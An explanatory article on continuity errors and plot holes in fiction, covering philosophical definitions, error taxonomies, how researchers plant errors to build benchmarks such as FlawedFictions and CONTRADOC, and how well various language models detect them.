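# Continuity errors and plot holes in long AI-generated stories: can language models detect and avoid them?

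## What counts as a continuity error in a story?

A continuity error is a statement in a story that contradicts what the rest of the story has established. For example, a character who died in the third chapter might speak in the ninth, or the same journey might take two days in one chapter and a week in another. Human novelists make such errors, and so do large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. By repeating this prediction, it can write a story of many thousands of words, and it can also answer questions about an existing story. Researchers therefore use LLMs both to write stories, which may contain errors, and to look for errors in stories. A model that finds or grades errors in a text is called an LLM judge.

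Measuring how good a judge is requires a text whose errors are already known. Suppose a story contains ten continuity errors, and the judge reports eight, of which six are real. Its precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of real errors that it reports, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a high score on only one raises F1 little. If the story has 500 sentences, ten of them wrong, a judge that reports all 500 has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.02 and its F1 about 0.04.

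All these numbers depend on what counts as a real error. Literary scholars, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on that question, and their answers are not fully consistent.

"Plot hole" is a broader term than "continuity error". *Cheap Plot Tricks, Plot Holes, and Narrative Design* (Ryan, 2009) gives its common meaning as an "inadvertent inconsistency in the logical and motivational texture of a story". The word "inadvertent" excludes stories such as Kafka's "Metamorphosis", where the central event is deliberately inexplicable but the rest of the world is consistent. The word "motivational" means that a plot hole can also lie in a character's reasons for acting, even if no two sentences contradict each other.

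*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025), which tests whether models notice plot holes, lists the usual types: continuity errors, out-of-character behaviour, factual errors, impossible events and unresolved storylines. *Titanic* (1997) contains a factual error: Jack remembers fishing in a lake that did not exist until five years after the ship sank. *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) contains an impossible event, when policemen trapped underground for months walk out clean-shaven. The prophecies in *Game of Thrones* that come to nothing are unresolved storylines. Sclar and colleagues study only continuity errors, which they argue are the most general type because out-of-character behaviour and impossible events also contradict something the story has established about a character or the setting.

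### The definition in symbols

Let f be a story and F the set of propositions that are true in it. Write F ∖ {φ} for all of these except one, φ, and ¬φ for the negation of φ. According to Sclar and colleagues, φ is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F ∖ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

A statement in a story is a continuity error if the rest of the story, taken as true, implies that the statement is false.

The standard example is Dr Watson's war wound. In some of Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories the wound is in Watson's shoulder, and in others it is in his leg, but Watson had only one wound, as the philosopher David Lewis (1983) points out in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*. The statement that the wound is in his leg is an error because it contradicts the other statements, which imply that his only wound is in his shoulder.

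Even this small inference uses something Doyle never wrote, namely that a shoulder is not a leg. Other cases need a good deal more. In *Citizen Kane* a group of reporters tries to discover what Kane meant by his dying word, "Rosebud", although, in Ryan's account, Kane died alone. Nobody in the film states that a man who dies alone has no one to hear him. The viewer supplies that. (Orson Welles, when somebody told him of the problem, reportedly stared for a long time and then said, "Don't you ever tell anyone of this.")

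For such cases, Sclar and colleagues have a second definition that takes the reader's beliefs into account, using a method from Lewis (1978). In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis asked what makes something true in a story when the text never mentions it. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. He considers the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, and among these the ones that differ least from ours. Whatever holds in all of those worlds is true in the story. Holmes has a liver, though Doyle never mentions it, because a world where the stories are true and Holmes lacks a liver differs more from ours than one where he has it. The test doesn't settle whether his liver is of average size.

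Lewis's second version measures distance from the beliefs that were openly shared in the community where the story originated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) shows the difference with "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed the victim. The species Doyle probably had in mind cannot climb ropes, so Holmes got the case wrong if we measure from the actual world. He solved it if we measure from what Doyle's public believed, and most readers would want that answer. On the first answer, the story would contain an error that hardly anyone could notice.

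Sclar and colleagues measure from the belief world of the reader, or of a community of readers. A belief p carries over into the story if the closest world in which the story's propositions and p all hold is nearer to the reader's belief world than the closest one in which the propositions hold and p fails. (They write this as an inequality between "similarities", which comes out right only if a smaller number means a closer world.) With TF(F) for the set of beliefs that carry over, the condition becomes

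isTrue(f, F ∖ {φ}) ∧ isTrue(f, TF(F ∖ {φ})) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

The choice of reader matters for old texts. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, mention a medieval tale that never states whether the Sun goes round the Earth. On Lewis's second version, the Sun does go round the Earth in that tale, since everyone then believed it did. A judge that assumes modern astronomy may find a contradiction in the tale where the first audience would have found none.

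### Liars, talking horses and things that change

The definition works for a character who lies only if someone first decides which sentences state facts of the story and which only report what a character claims. In a Norwegian folk tale in the test by Sclar and colleagues, a traveller's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house on Christmas Eve. A year later a troll calls to ask whether Halvor still has his big cat. Halvor answers that she is lying under the stove and now has seven kittens, fiercer than herself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, reported a continuity error because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Halvor is bluffing. Under the definition there is no error, provided that F contains "Halvor tells the troll that he has the bear" and not "Halvor has the bear". The formula doesn't determine which of these sentences belongs in F.

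An unreliable narrator raises the same problem for the whole text. Badura and Berto treat whatever the text states explicitly as true in the story, but only if the narrator is reliable. Their rule would fail for Charles Kinbote, the narrator of Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, whose word the reader cannot simply accept. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman whose boasts grow steeper with every line. In the story the song tells, the stockman is lying. Lewis could not explain how pretending to be a man who pretends to tell the truth differs from pretending to be a man who tells it, though listeners grasp the difference. A checker that puts every sentence of such a narrator into F will report the narrator's contradictions as the author's errors.

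The talking horse shows a weakness in the second definition itself. If a horse speaks in just one sentence of a fairy tale, the definition requires setting that sentence aside. Nothing in the rest of the tale conflicts with every reader's belief that horses cannot talk, so the belief carries over into the story and the horse's speech counts as an error. Read literally, the definition would make the first magical event in any story an error if it is also the only one.

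Sclar and colleagues clearly do not want this result. They count it as a model's mistake when Claude 3.5 Sonnet objects to Kulloo, a dog in an Indian tale who comes back from the dead to testify in court. Claude objected that the tale had established nothing supernatural, but Kulloo had been talking since the beginning. The other scenes with a talking dog are enough to block the ordinary belief that dogs can't talk. For the lone horse, readers have to rely on their knowledge of the genre. Lewis allowed for this in 1983. His dragon Scrulch breathes fire even if his own tale never mentions it, because readers combine what they learn from all their dragon stories. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, argues that Lewis's account, developed along these lines, can resist the standard objections. A continuity checker must therefore include "in fairy tales, animals may talk" among the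 reader's beliefs.

The same sentence can therefore be acceptable in one story and an error in another. When Sclar and colleagues had models retell fairy tales in a modern setting, they found cases such as a horse that still talked to its owner without surprising any character. They class this as an impossible event because the modern setting implies that horses do not talk.

Facts that change over time cause a different problem, because F is a set without dates. "The dragon is asleep" and "the dragon is chasing the prince" contradict each other only if they hold at the same moment. Each proposition therefore needs a validity interval, the stretch of story time over which it is true. But dates alone do not settle every case. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary of the tale left out the waking. Sclar and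 colleagues call the result a clear contradiction, and most readers would agree, even though the dragon could have slept first and chased the prince later. Readers assume that a year's sleep lasts a year unless something interrupts it. To detect such errors, a human or machine reader needs some idea of which facts persist, such as the location of an old wound, and what can end them, as dye can change hair colour.

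### Which statement is the error?

Three statements about Watson conflict: he was wounded in the shoulder, he was wounded in the leg, and he had only one wound. Any two of them together imply that the third is false. All three are therefore errors under the definition, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the others.

When two passages in a story conflict, researchers treat the later one as the error. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge to count errors in long machine-written stories, treating earlier content as true and checking later content against it. Sclar and colleagues plant errors by taking a fact from the first act and negating it in later acts. This convention is sensible for scoring, but a novelist who finds the conflict may well prefer to change the earlier passage. In a detective story, the last chapter may disprove an alibi established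 in the first chapters, in which case the later statement is true. Li and colleagues concede that their method, which classifies content as either consistent or contradictory, cannot distinguish a surprise ending or strategically delayed information from a real mistake.

Classical logic creates a deeper difficulty, because a contradiction implies every statement. If A and not-A are both true, then "A or B" is true for any B, because A is true. Since not-A is also true, B must be true. If we set aside the statement that Holmes lives in Baker Street, the remaining statements still contain the contradiction about the wound, so they imply that he does not live there. Under the definition, his address is therefore a continuity error, and so is every other statement in the stories.

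On Lewis's account, every statement is true in an inconsistent story, because there is no possible world where someone tells the story as known fact, and so no world that could provide a counterexample. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this consequence and call it too harsh for accidental slips that leave the plot usable, but they consider remedies beyond the scope of their work.

Lewis proposed dividing an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and asking what is true in each. He first suggested that something is true in the whole story if it is true in every fragment, but by 1983 he favoured counting it as true if it is true in at least one. Under the later rule, it is true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder and true that it is in his leg, but not true that it is in both. A fragment need not be as large as consistency allows. Lewis believed that Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity*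 changes its conception of time travel part way through, and he suggested that the book without its final chapters might serve as a natural fragment.

Badura and Berto reply that some contradictions are deliberate. In Graham Priest's story "Sylvan's Box", the narrator opens a box that is empty and also has a figurine in it. No consistent fragment of the story contains this contradiction, so both of Lewis's rules miss the point of the story. Badura and Berto add impossible worlds to the theory, in which a contradiction can be true without making every other statement true.

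To find errors, it is enough to report the smallest groups of statements that cannot all be true together, without deciding which statement is wrong. Watson's three statements form such a group, and the Baker Street address is not part of any. The judge used by Li and colleagues works roughly this way, since it has to pair two passages and explain why they conflict. Two passages are often enough because the reader's beliefs supply whatever else the contradiction needs.

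### Harmless and unbridgeable holes

None of this accounts for how much an error matters. Ryan calls the hole in *Citizen Kane* relatively harmless. A servant could have heard Kane's dying word, and Kane could have died alone some hours later. Of the two incompatible facts, only the dying word drives the later plot. His solitary death is a comment on his life, and the plot would still make sense without it.

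Ryan considers the truly unbridgeable plot holes to be decisions by characters that blatantly violate common sense. The hungry wolf meets Little Red Riding Hood in the forest but does not eat her. Instead, he runs ahead, eats the grandmother and waits in her bed. Ryan explains that storytellers tend to begin with a climactic scene and build the chain of events backwards from it. The wolf has to spare the girl in the forest so that the bedroom scene can happen. *The Da Vinci Code* has a similar hole, since its heroes repeatedly risk their lives to escape the French police, who have no solid evidence against them.

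Sclar and colleagues deliberately put both kinds under one heading, but the wolf fits their definition badly. Nothing in the tale establishes that he eats at the first opportunity, so his behaviour contradicts the story only if the reader believes that hungry wolves reliably do so. The definition applies most clearly to errors like a misplaced wound that doesn't affect the plot, and least clearly to the holes that Ryan considers most harmful. A count of continuity errors is therefore a poor measure of how badly a story's logic has failed.

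### Five categories and 19 subtypes

Li and colleagues sort errors much more finely than the usual list does. The last column below gives the nearest of the usual types.

| Category | Subtypes | Nearest usual type |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | absolute time contradictions, duration contradictions, simultaneity contradictions, causeless effects, causal logic violations, abandoned plot elements | continuity error; for abandoned elements, unresolved storyline |
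| Characterization | memory contradictions, knowledge contradictions, skill fluctuations, forgotten abilities | out-of-character behaviour, in part |
| World-building and setting | core rules violations, social norms violations, geographical contradictions | impossible event; continuity error |
| Factual and detail consistency | appearance mismatches, nomenclature confusions, quantitative mismatches | continuity error |
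| Narrative and style | perspective confusions, tone inconsistencies, style shifts | none |

The usual list and the scheme of Li and colleagues use the word "factual" differently. In the usual list, a factual error is a mistake about the real world, like Jack's lake. Li and colleagues use the factual category for details within the story, such as eye colour, names and the size of an army. Their scheme places anachronisms, such as a medieval character using modern concepts, elsewhere.

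Several subtypes are not contradictions. An abandoned plot element is a mystery, goal or promised confrontation that the author introduces and never mentions again. All the statements in such a story can be true together, and the error is an omission. The judge's instructions illustrate tone inconsistency with a solemn funeral at which Bob suddenly slips on a banana peel. That may be bad writing, but both things can happen in the same story world. A style shift, such as a change from elaborate sentences to simple ones, affects the prose and not the facts of the story's world.

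Other cases are borderline. A causeless effect is a skill or object that appears without preparation, and a forgotten ability is an ability that a character doesn't use when it would solve the problem. Like the wolf's restraint, they contradict the story only if the reader assumes something further, in these cases that skills and objects have to come from somewhere and that people use the abilities they have.

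The totals that Li and colleagues report therefore include more than continuity errors in the strict sense. Readers can use the separate category scores to leave out narrative and style. Abandoned plot elements are harder to leave out because the timeline and plot logic score combines them with conflicting dates and durations.

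## How do researchers plant errors in stories to build a test?

Measuring precision and recall requires a complete list of a story's errors, and nobody has one for an ordinary novel. Readers can collect natural errors, which the writer made unintentionally, but they cannot know how many they have missed. Researchers therefore usually take a story that appears sound and plant a continuity error in it, so that they know where the error is and which other passage it contradicts.

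Planting errors also makes it harder for a model to pass the test from memory. Film fans have listed famous plot holes online for years, and an LLM trained on those lists might name the hole in *Citizen Kane* without reasoning about the film. A program that plants errors can produce new test items at any time, including after a model has finished training.

The hard part is making sure that an altered story really contradicts itself.

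### Early attempts

Chadalapaka, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification*, took 2,000 popular stories from two Reddit forums and altered one sentence in each. Their program picks a sentence at random and finds its first verb. If the verb is a form of "to be" or has no antonym, the program adds "not". Otherwise it replaces the verb with an antonym. A model then has to identify the altered sentence.

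They define a continuity error almost exactly as Sclar and colleagues later did, but random negation often fails to produce one. Replacing a sentence s with ¬s creates an error only if the rest of the story implies s, and most sentences are in a story because they add something the rest doesn't imply. If "The old man laughed" becomes "The old man cried", and nothing else depends on his mood, the result is a slightly different story with no contradiction.

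Sclar and colleagues make a similar criticism, and add that as far as they know nobody checked the altered stories. Human readers reached an F1 of only 0.5 on a sample of ten, possibly because they overlooked errors or because some of the stories had none. The set also contains no unaltered stories, so it can't be used to measure how often a model wrongly reports an error in a sound story.

In *Claim Verification for Fictional Narratives with Large Language Models*, a 2024 Stanford student project, Kong and Xu argued that random negation ignores the context and tends to break the grammar. They instead had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read each of 1,000 Reddit stories and insert one major continuity error, one to three sentences long. The model also reported how many line breaks came before the insertion, and they used this number as the correct answer. Both the errors and the answer key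 therefore depended on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not a strong model even in 2024.

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) used people to check its planted contradictions. The documents are news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories of 100 to 2,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4 contradicts several statements in each document, once with minimal changes and once in fresh wording. A program then tries each version both as a replacement for the original statement and as an addition elsewhere in the document, with the original left in place. Adding the contradiction avoids the problem with random negation, because the statement it conflicts with is still in the text.

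Two automatic filters remove clumsy results. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text, and rejects any document whose perplexity rises by more than a small threshold. The other uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to test whether the new sentence fits between its neighbours. Two annotators then read each remaining document with the conflicting passages highlighted and judge whether it contradicts itself.

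The finished set has 449 documents with a contradiction, 141 of them stories, and 442 without. The contradiction replaced an existing statement in 271 of the 449 documents and was added as new text in the other 178. Some of the 442 were altered to include a contradiction, but neither annotator found one.

The set is a limited test of continuity in long fiction. In about two-thirds of the 449 documents, the conflicting statements are within four sentences of each other. Of the stories, 40% contain a contradiction of mood, such as a rescue team that searches for a boy worriedly in one place and happily in another. Li, Raheja and Kumar also concede that the contradictions a program inserts do not always resemble human mistakes. Researchers still use the set, and *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports results on it for GPT-4o,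 an OpenAI model from 2024.

### FlawedFictionsMaker

Sclar and colleagues plant errors with a program called FlawedFictionsMaker, which rewrites a story around one changed fact. They use GPT-4 Turbo for the rewriting, because they found it much better at that step, and GPT-4o for every other step that needs an LLM.

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts, A₁, A₂ and A₃. A₁ introduces the characters and the setting, A₂ develops the main conflict, and A₃ resolves it.
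2. GPT-4o lists the facts that A₁ establishes, each with an opposite. If the princess hated the peasant farmer, the opposite might be that she was fond of him. It then scores each fact from 1 to 4 by how much of the later acts would change if the fact were false. The program keeps facts that score 2 (one or two events or pieces of dialogue would change) or 3 (many would, but not all). With a score of 1 nothing in the later acts would change, and with a 4 the whole story would.
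3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if the chosen fact had been false from the start. Its instructions are to change as little as possible, to imply the new fact without stating it baldly, and to mark every altered line.
4. The program discards the rewritten first act and restores the original one. The result is A₁ followed by A₂′ and A₃′, the rewritten later acts.
5. The program drops any story in which a later act came back unchanged, or in which GPT-4 Turbo made more than five changes. GPT-4o then examines the marked lines five times, and the story survives only if it finds a continuity error at least four times.
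6. At least three people read the story together with GPT-4o's explanation of the error. The story enters the test if a majority of them agree that the error is legitimate.

The later acts are rewritten in step 3 because changing one fact often affects others. If a character's nationality changes, for instance, the name may have to change too. A single negated sentence would also contradict the first act, but the rewritten acts are meant to be consistent with each other and to contradict only the beginning.

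One of the finished items is an Irish tale told by Michael Hart. On his way from Dublin he stops at a house, where some girls give him meat by the fire. The fact from the first act is that the girls then go out and he "did not see them again". After dark two men carry in a corpse and make him roast it on a spit. They throw him out into a wild night because he has no story to tell. One of them brings him back when he has thought of one, the story of what they have just done to him. In the morning he wakes in a green field.

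The girls reappear in the rewritten acts, although an earlier sentence says they left. They notice his fear when the corpse arrives and stay close by. When the men throw him out, the girls follow, looking concerned. By morning they have vanished, and he wonders whether they were only silent witnesses. The main plot is otherwise intact, and a reader who has forgotten the sentence about their leaving will find nothing wrong.

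Some items are less clear. In an Arthurian tale, Sir Launcelot is gentle and always the first to rejoice in another knight's renown. The rewritten ending looks ahead to the downfall of Arthur's court "after long years" and blames the court's rivalries partly on Launcelot's aloofness and pursuit of personal glory. The annotators accepted this as a contradiction, but a reader could also conclude that Launcelot's character had changed over those years.

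### Two test sets and their scores

Sclar and colleagues collected the short stories for their main set, FlawedFictions, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Annotators checked about 300 altered stories, and 207 of them entered the set. The set also has 207 unaltered stories, for a total of 414 items averaging 731 words. Most are fairy tales, myths and legends, with some historical fiction. The longer set, FlawedFictionsLong, has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, of which 97 contain a planted error and 103 are unaltered.

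Both sets test direct judgment, in which a model is given the whole text and asked whether, and where, the text contradicts itself. In the yes-or-no task, the model only has to say whether there is a continuity error. It is scored on accuracy, the share of stories it classifies correctly.

A model could answer "yes" for a bad reason, so there is also a localization task. Here the model must quote the sentences that introduce the error and the sentences that the error contradicts. For the Irish tale, it would have to quote at least one sentence that brings the girls back and also the one in which they leave for good. One correct sentence of each kind is enough. The score is called CEEval-Full:

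CEEval-Full = (unaltered stories judged sound + planted errors correctly located) / all stories

A model that always answers "no error" is correct only on the unaltered stories, so it scores 207/414 (0.50) on FlawedFictions and 103/200 (about 0.51) on FlawedFictionsLong.

This makes middling scores hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 100 altered and 100 unaltered stories. A model reports an error in 80 of the altered stories, locating it correctly in 60, and wrongly reports an error in 50 of the unaltered ones. Its accuracy is (80 + 50)/200 = 0.65, and its CEEval-Full score is (60 + 50)/200 = 0.55. It located most of the planted errors, but its CEEval-Full score is only 0.05 higher than that of a model that never reports an error. Sclar and colleagues therefore also report CEEval-Pos, which covers only the altered stories. The first model scores 0.60 on CEEval-Pos, and the second scores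 zero.

(They give their random baseline a CEEval-Full of 0.00. By the rule as stated, a coin toss should earn about 0.25, since it would clear half of the unaltered stories. The baseline that always answers "no error" is the better one to compare with.)

### Are the unaltered stories sound?

An annotator can confirm a planted error by comparing a few marked lines with the rest of the story. Confirming that a story has no errors would require comparing every passage with every other. Sclar and colleagues did not ask annotators to do this, and treated the published originals as free of errors.

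They did examine cases where a model had reported an error in an original story. Annotators judged these reports the same way they judged the planted errors. They accepted 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 of 17 from OpenAI's o3-mini, 3 of 37 from GPT-4o and 2 of 54 from GPT-4o-mini. The final scores exclude the stories concerned.

About 70% of the planted errors passed the human check, against 22% of Claude's false alarms, so the labels separate two different groups of stories. But some old tales clearly contain natural errors, and the check could find only those that one of these four models had reported. Any others are still in the set with the label "no error", and a better model that reports one will lose marks for it. This problem was small when models scored far below the maximum, but it grows as they improve. It is milder in the altered stories, where a model that reports a natural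 error and misses the planted one gets credit on the yes-or-no task but not for localization.

The labels in FlawedFictionsLong are less well verified. Long stories are tiring and expensive to check, so hired annotators examined only a third of them, and the paper's lead author examined the rest alone.

### Can a model pass without finding the contradiction?

Many of the original stories are famous, and an LLM may have memorized them almost word for word. It could then answer "yes" because Michael Hart's tale differs from the memorized version, without detecting that the girls' return is impossible.

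Style can also reveal a planted error, because the original stories are old and GPT-4 Turbo's additions do not always match their prose. In a passage about Launcelot's early fame, for example, the altered version calls his role on one mission "a testament to his unmatched skills", which sounds little like the sentences around it. A model could learn that such a mismatch in style usually means the story contains an error.

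Neither clue is enough for localization, because the model must also quote the original sentence that the error contradicts, and that sentence's style isn't unusual. A model could more easily use these clues to guess the answer to the yes-or-no task. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses FlawedFictions, keeps only this task because its answers are easy to verify.

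Sclar and colleagues argue that the models they tested cannot have been using such clues, because the models so often reported errors in unaltered stories, which a model that recognised the originals would not have done. The argument is fair for those models, but it doesn't carry over to later models with fewer false alarms.

They also have more direct evidence from two other versions of the test, in which the error-free stories contain machine-written sentences too. In one version, these stories are the complete rewrites from step 3, with the rewritten first act left in place. They differ from the famous originals and have the same style of additions as the flawed stories, but the changed fact stays consistent throughout. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on this version as on the original test. If the models had relied on memory or on the seam, their scores should have dropped.

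In the other version, GPT-4o received each flawed story with an explanation of its error and added context to resolve it. Both models scored much lower when these repaired stories were used as the error-free ones. One explanation is that the models notice two conflicting sentences and ignore the passage that reconciles them, which would be a serious weakness in a continuity checker. Another is that many of the repairs failed. In the Irish tale, GPT-4o might add that the girls came home at nightfall, but unless it also removed the words "did not see them again", the contradiction would remain and the story would be wrongly labeled error-free. Nobody checked the repaired stories, so the result fits either explanation. An annotator could find out which explanation holds for a sample of them fairly quickly, by reading only the passages that GPT-4o added and the two passages they were meant to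 reconcile.

### Which errors get through the filters?

A planted error stays in the test only if GPT-4o recognises it in at least four of five attempts, with the suspicious lines already marked. If GPT-4o recognises an error with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the error passes with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). This is 0.92 for p = 0.9, but only 0.53 for p = 0.7 and 0.19 for p = 0.5. The check therefore removes most errors that are hard to see even when someone points at them. The human check also tends to remove such errors, since the annotators see the suspected error and an explanation of it.

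Without a filter, the test set would fill up with failed alterations. The filtered test is still not easy, because finding an unmarked error is much harder than recognising a marked one. But a model's recall on the test probably overstates its recall on subtle errors.

The scoring in step 2 also excludes errors in details that the later acts don't depend on, which can include a heroine's eye colour. Such details score 1 and drop out, but Li and colleagues count a change of eye colour as an error, under appearance mismatches. Planted errors also tend to leave several traces, as the girls in the Irish tale do, whereas a writer who forgets a detail may get it wrong only once. Every planted error in these sets contradicts the first act, so two scenes near the end of a story contradict each other only if the rewriting causes it by accident.

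### Newer sets

Researchers can also plant an error by changing the earlier passage and leaving the later sentence alone. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of short stories. The two stories in a pair are almost identical and share a target sentence, such as Mary ordering a cheeseburger. An earlier passage describes her as a vegetarian in the incoherent story, but in a way that fits the order in the coherent one.

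Eighteen of the pairs come from psychology experiments on how people read, and most of those date from 1993. De Langis and colleagues wrote seven more with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. Both stories in a pair contain the same target sentence, so its style gives no clue to which story is incoherent, and the coherent story serves as a control for the incoherent one.

The set is small, and its conflicts are weaker than those in the Irish tale. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, and in 10, an event does not suit the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant. Both kinds of event are possible, so under the strict definition, Tim's jeans are a continuity error only if the reader believes that nobody ever dresses that way for such a place.

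NC Bench (2026), a website that compares LLMs, tests them as continuity editors. Each model gets a story bible, a list of settled facts about a story's characters, places and objects, and has to report every detail in a passage that conflicts with the list. In a July 2026 run, the list had seven entries and the passage 734 words; in a run from May, the list had 40 entries. NC Bench also has a "red herring" test for false alarms, in which the correct answer is that there are no violations. One text in that test is about 1,594 words long.

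With a story bible, the model compares each statement with a short list instead of searching the story for whatever the statement might contradict. A good result on this test is therefore only weak evidence that the model can judge a story directly, without one. The overall score for finding violations averages recall, precision and a third mark for "structural validity", so the separate figures are more useful.

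Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 machine-written stories, but they did so to check an automated judge.

### How short the stories are

An 80,000-word novel is about 110 times as long as the average story in FlawedFictions and 20 times as long as the longest one in FlawedFictionsLong. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the length, because a contradiction can arise between any two sentences. Fifty sentences form 1,225 pairs, while 5,000 form about 12.5 million, and some contradictions involve three sentences. Sclar and colleagues call the 4,000-word limit significant because plot holes are more common in long works such as feature films and book series.

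They kept the stories short mainly to limit the burden on human annotators. They paid about $6,500 to have roughly 350 stories checked, or nearly $19 a story. At the same price per word, checking a single planted error in an 80,000-word novel would cost about $2,000.

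## Do models notice errors planted in stories?

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov built the FlawedFictions test and published their results in April 2025. The best model judged whether short stories contained errors about as accurately as English students did. On stories nearly four times as long, no model did much better than one that never reports an error. The models tested are now well out of date, since the newest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025.

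### Scores on short stories

The table shows selected results on FlawedFictions, whose stories average 731 words. Accuracy scores only the yes-or-no answer on whether a story contains an error, while CEEval-Full also requires the model to quote the right sentences. A model that always answers "no error" scores 0.50 on both. o1 and o3-mini are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. "Step by step" marks ordinary models instructed to do the same.

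| Model or readers | Accuracy | CEEval-Full | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
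| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| English majors (50 stories) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The human readers were nine undergraduates majoring in English. They judged 50 of the stories, with three answers per story and the same instructions as the models. They were paid $5 per answer for an estimated 15 minutes' work, plus a 30% bonus if they classified more than 70% of their stories correctly. With only 50 stories, the true human accuracy could easily be 0.1 higher or lower, so the tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only approximate. A professional continuity editor taking notes might also do much better than these students.

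o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking have similar accuracy, but they fail in opposite ways. Take 100 altered and 100 unaltered stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports an error in 88 of the altered ones. Its precision of 0.61 means that it reports errors in about 88/0.61 = 144 stories altogether, so about 56 of the unaltered stories get a false alarm. o1 reports an error in 42 of the altered stories and in only about two of the unaltered ones. If o1 reports an error there very probably is one, but it misses most of them.

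Precision also depends on how common errors are, and half the stories in this test have one. If only one story in ten did, and the rates of detection and false alarm stayed the same, o1's precision would fall from 0.96 to about 0.7, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.61 to about 0.15. Most of the errors Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported to an editor would then be false alarms.

The English majors' results were closer to o1's than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They reported an error in 64% of the altered stories and wrongly reported one in about 12% of the unaltered stories. According to Ahuja and colleagues, they mostly made mistakes because they overlooked a detail, and rarely because they reasoned badly about the details they had noticed.

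Recall overstates how well models find planted errors, because a model can answer "yes" for the wrong reason. In the tale of Halvor and the white bear, the planted error is that the trolls are puzzled at "not finding their usual feast", although the household has laid the tables with porridge, fish and sausages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error in this story but described Halvor's bluff about owning the bear, so it was right on the yes-or-no task but wrong on localization. Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error in 83% of the altered stories and located the planted one in 64%. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the figures are 73% and 34%.

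### Longer stories

The stories in FlawedFictionsLong average 2,703 words. The next table shows, for both sets, the share of planted errors that each model located and the share of unaltered stories in which it reported an error. The false-alarm shares are approximate because they were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Located, short | Located, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | CEEval-Full, long |
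|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, medium effort | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
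| o3-mini, high effort | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

o1 had the best accuracy on the long stories, 0.61, and a CEEval-Full of 0.53. Always answering "no error" earns 0.51 on both. GPT-4 Turbo, working step by step, tied with o1 on CEEval-Full by reporting an error in only 6% of the altered stories and locating 3%. On this measure, then, the best long-story results belong to models that hardly ever report anything.

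Claude 3.7 Sonnet located 47% of the planted errors, about four times o1's share, but it also reported an error in nearly nine out of ten stories that had none. Which model is more useful depends on whether someone is willing to check the reports. No human readers were tested on the long version, so it is unknown how much English majors' scores would have dropped.

Longer stories are clearly harder for these models, but length may not explain the whole drop. The long stories are all fairy tales from a different collection, and their labels are less well verified. Within the short set, Ahuja and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a story's word count and whether the model got full credit for it. The correlation was negative for all 14 models and significant for 13, but never stronger than −0.2, which would account for 4% of the variation in results. However, half of the short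 stories have between 569 and 924 words, so the set is a poor test of the effect of length.

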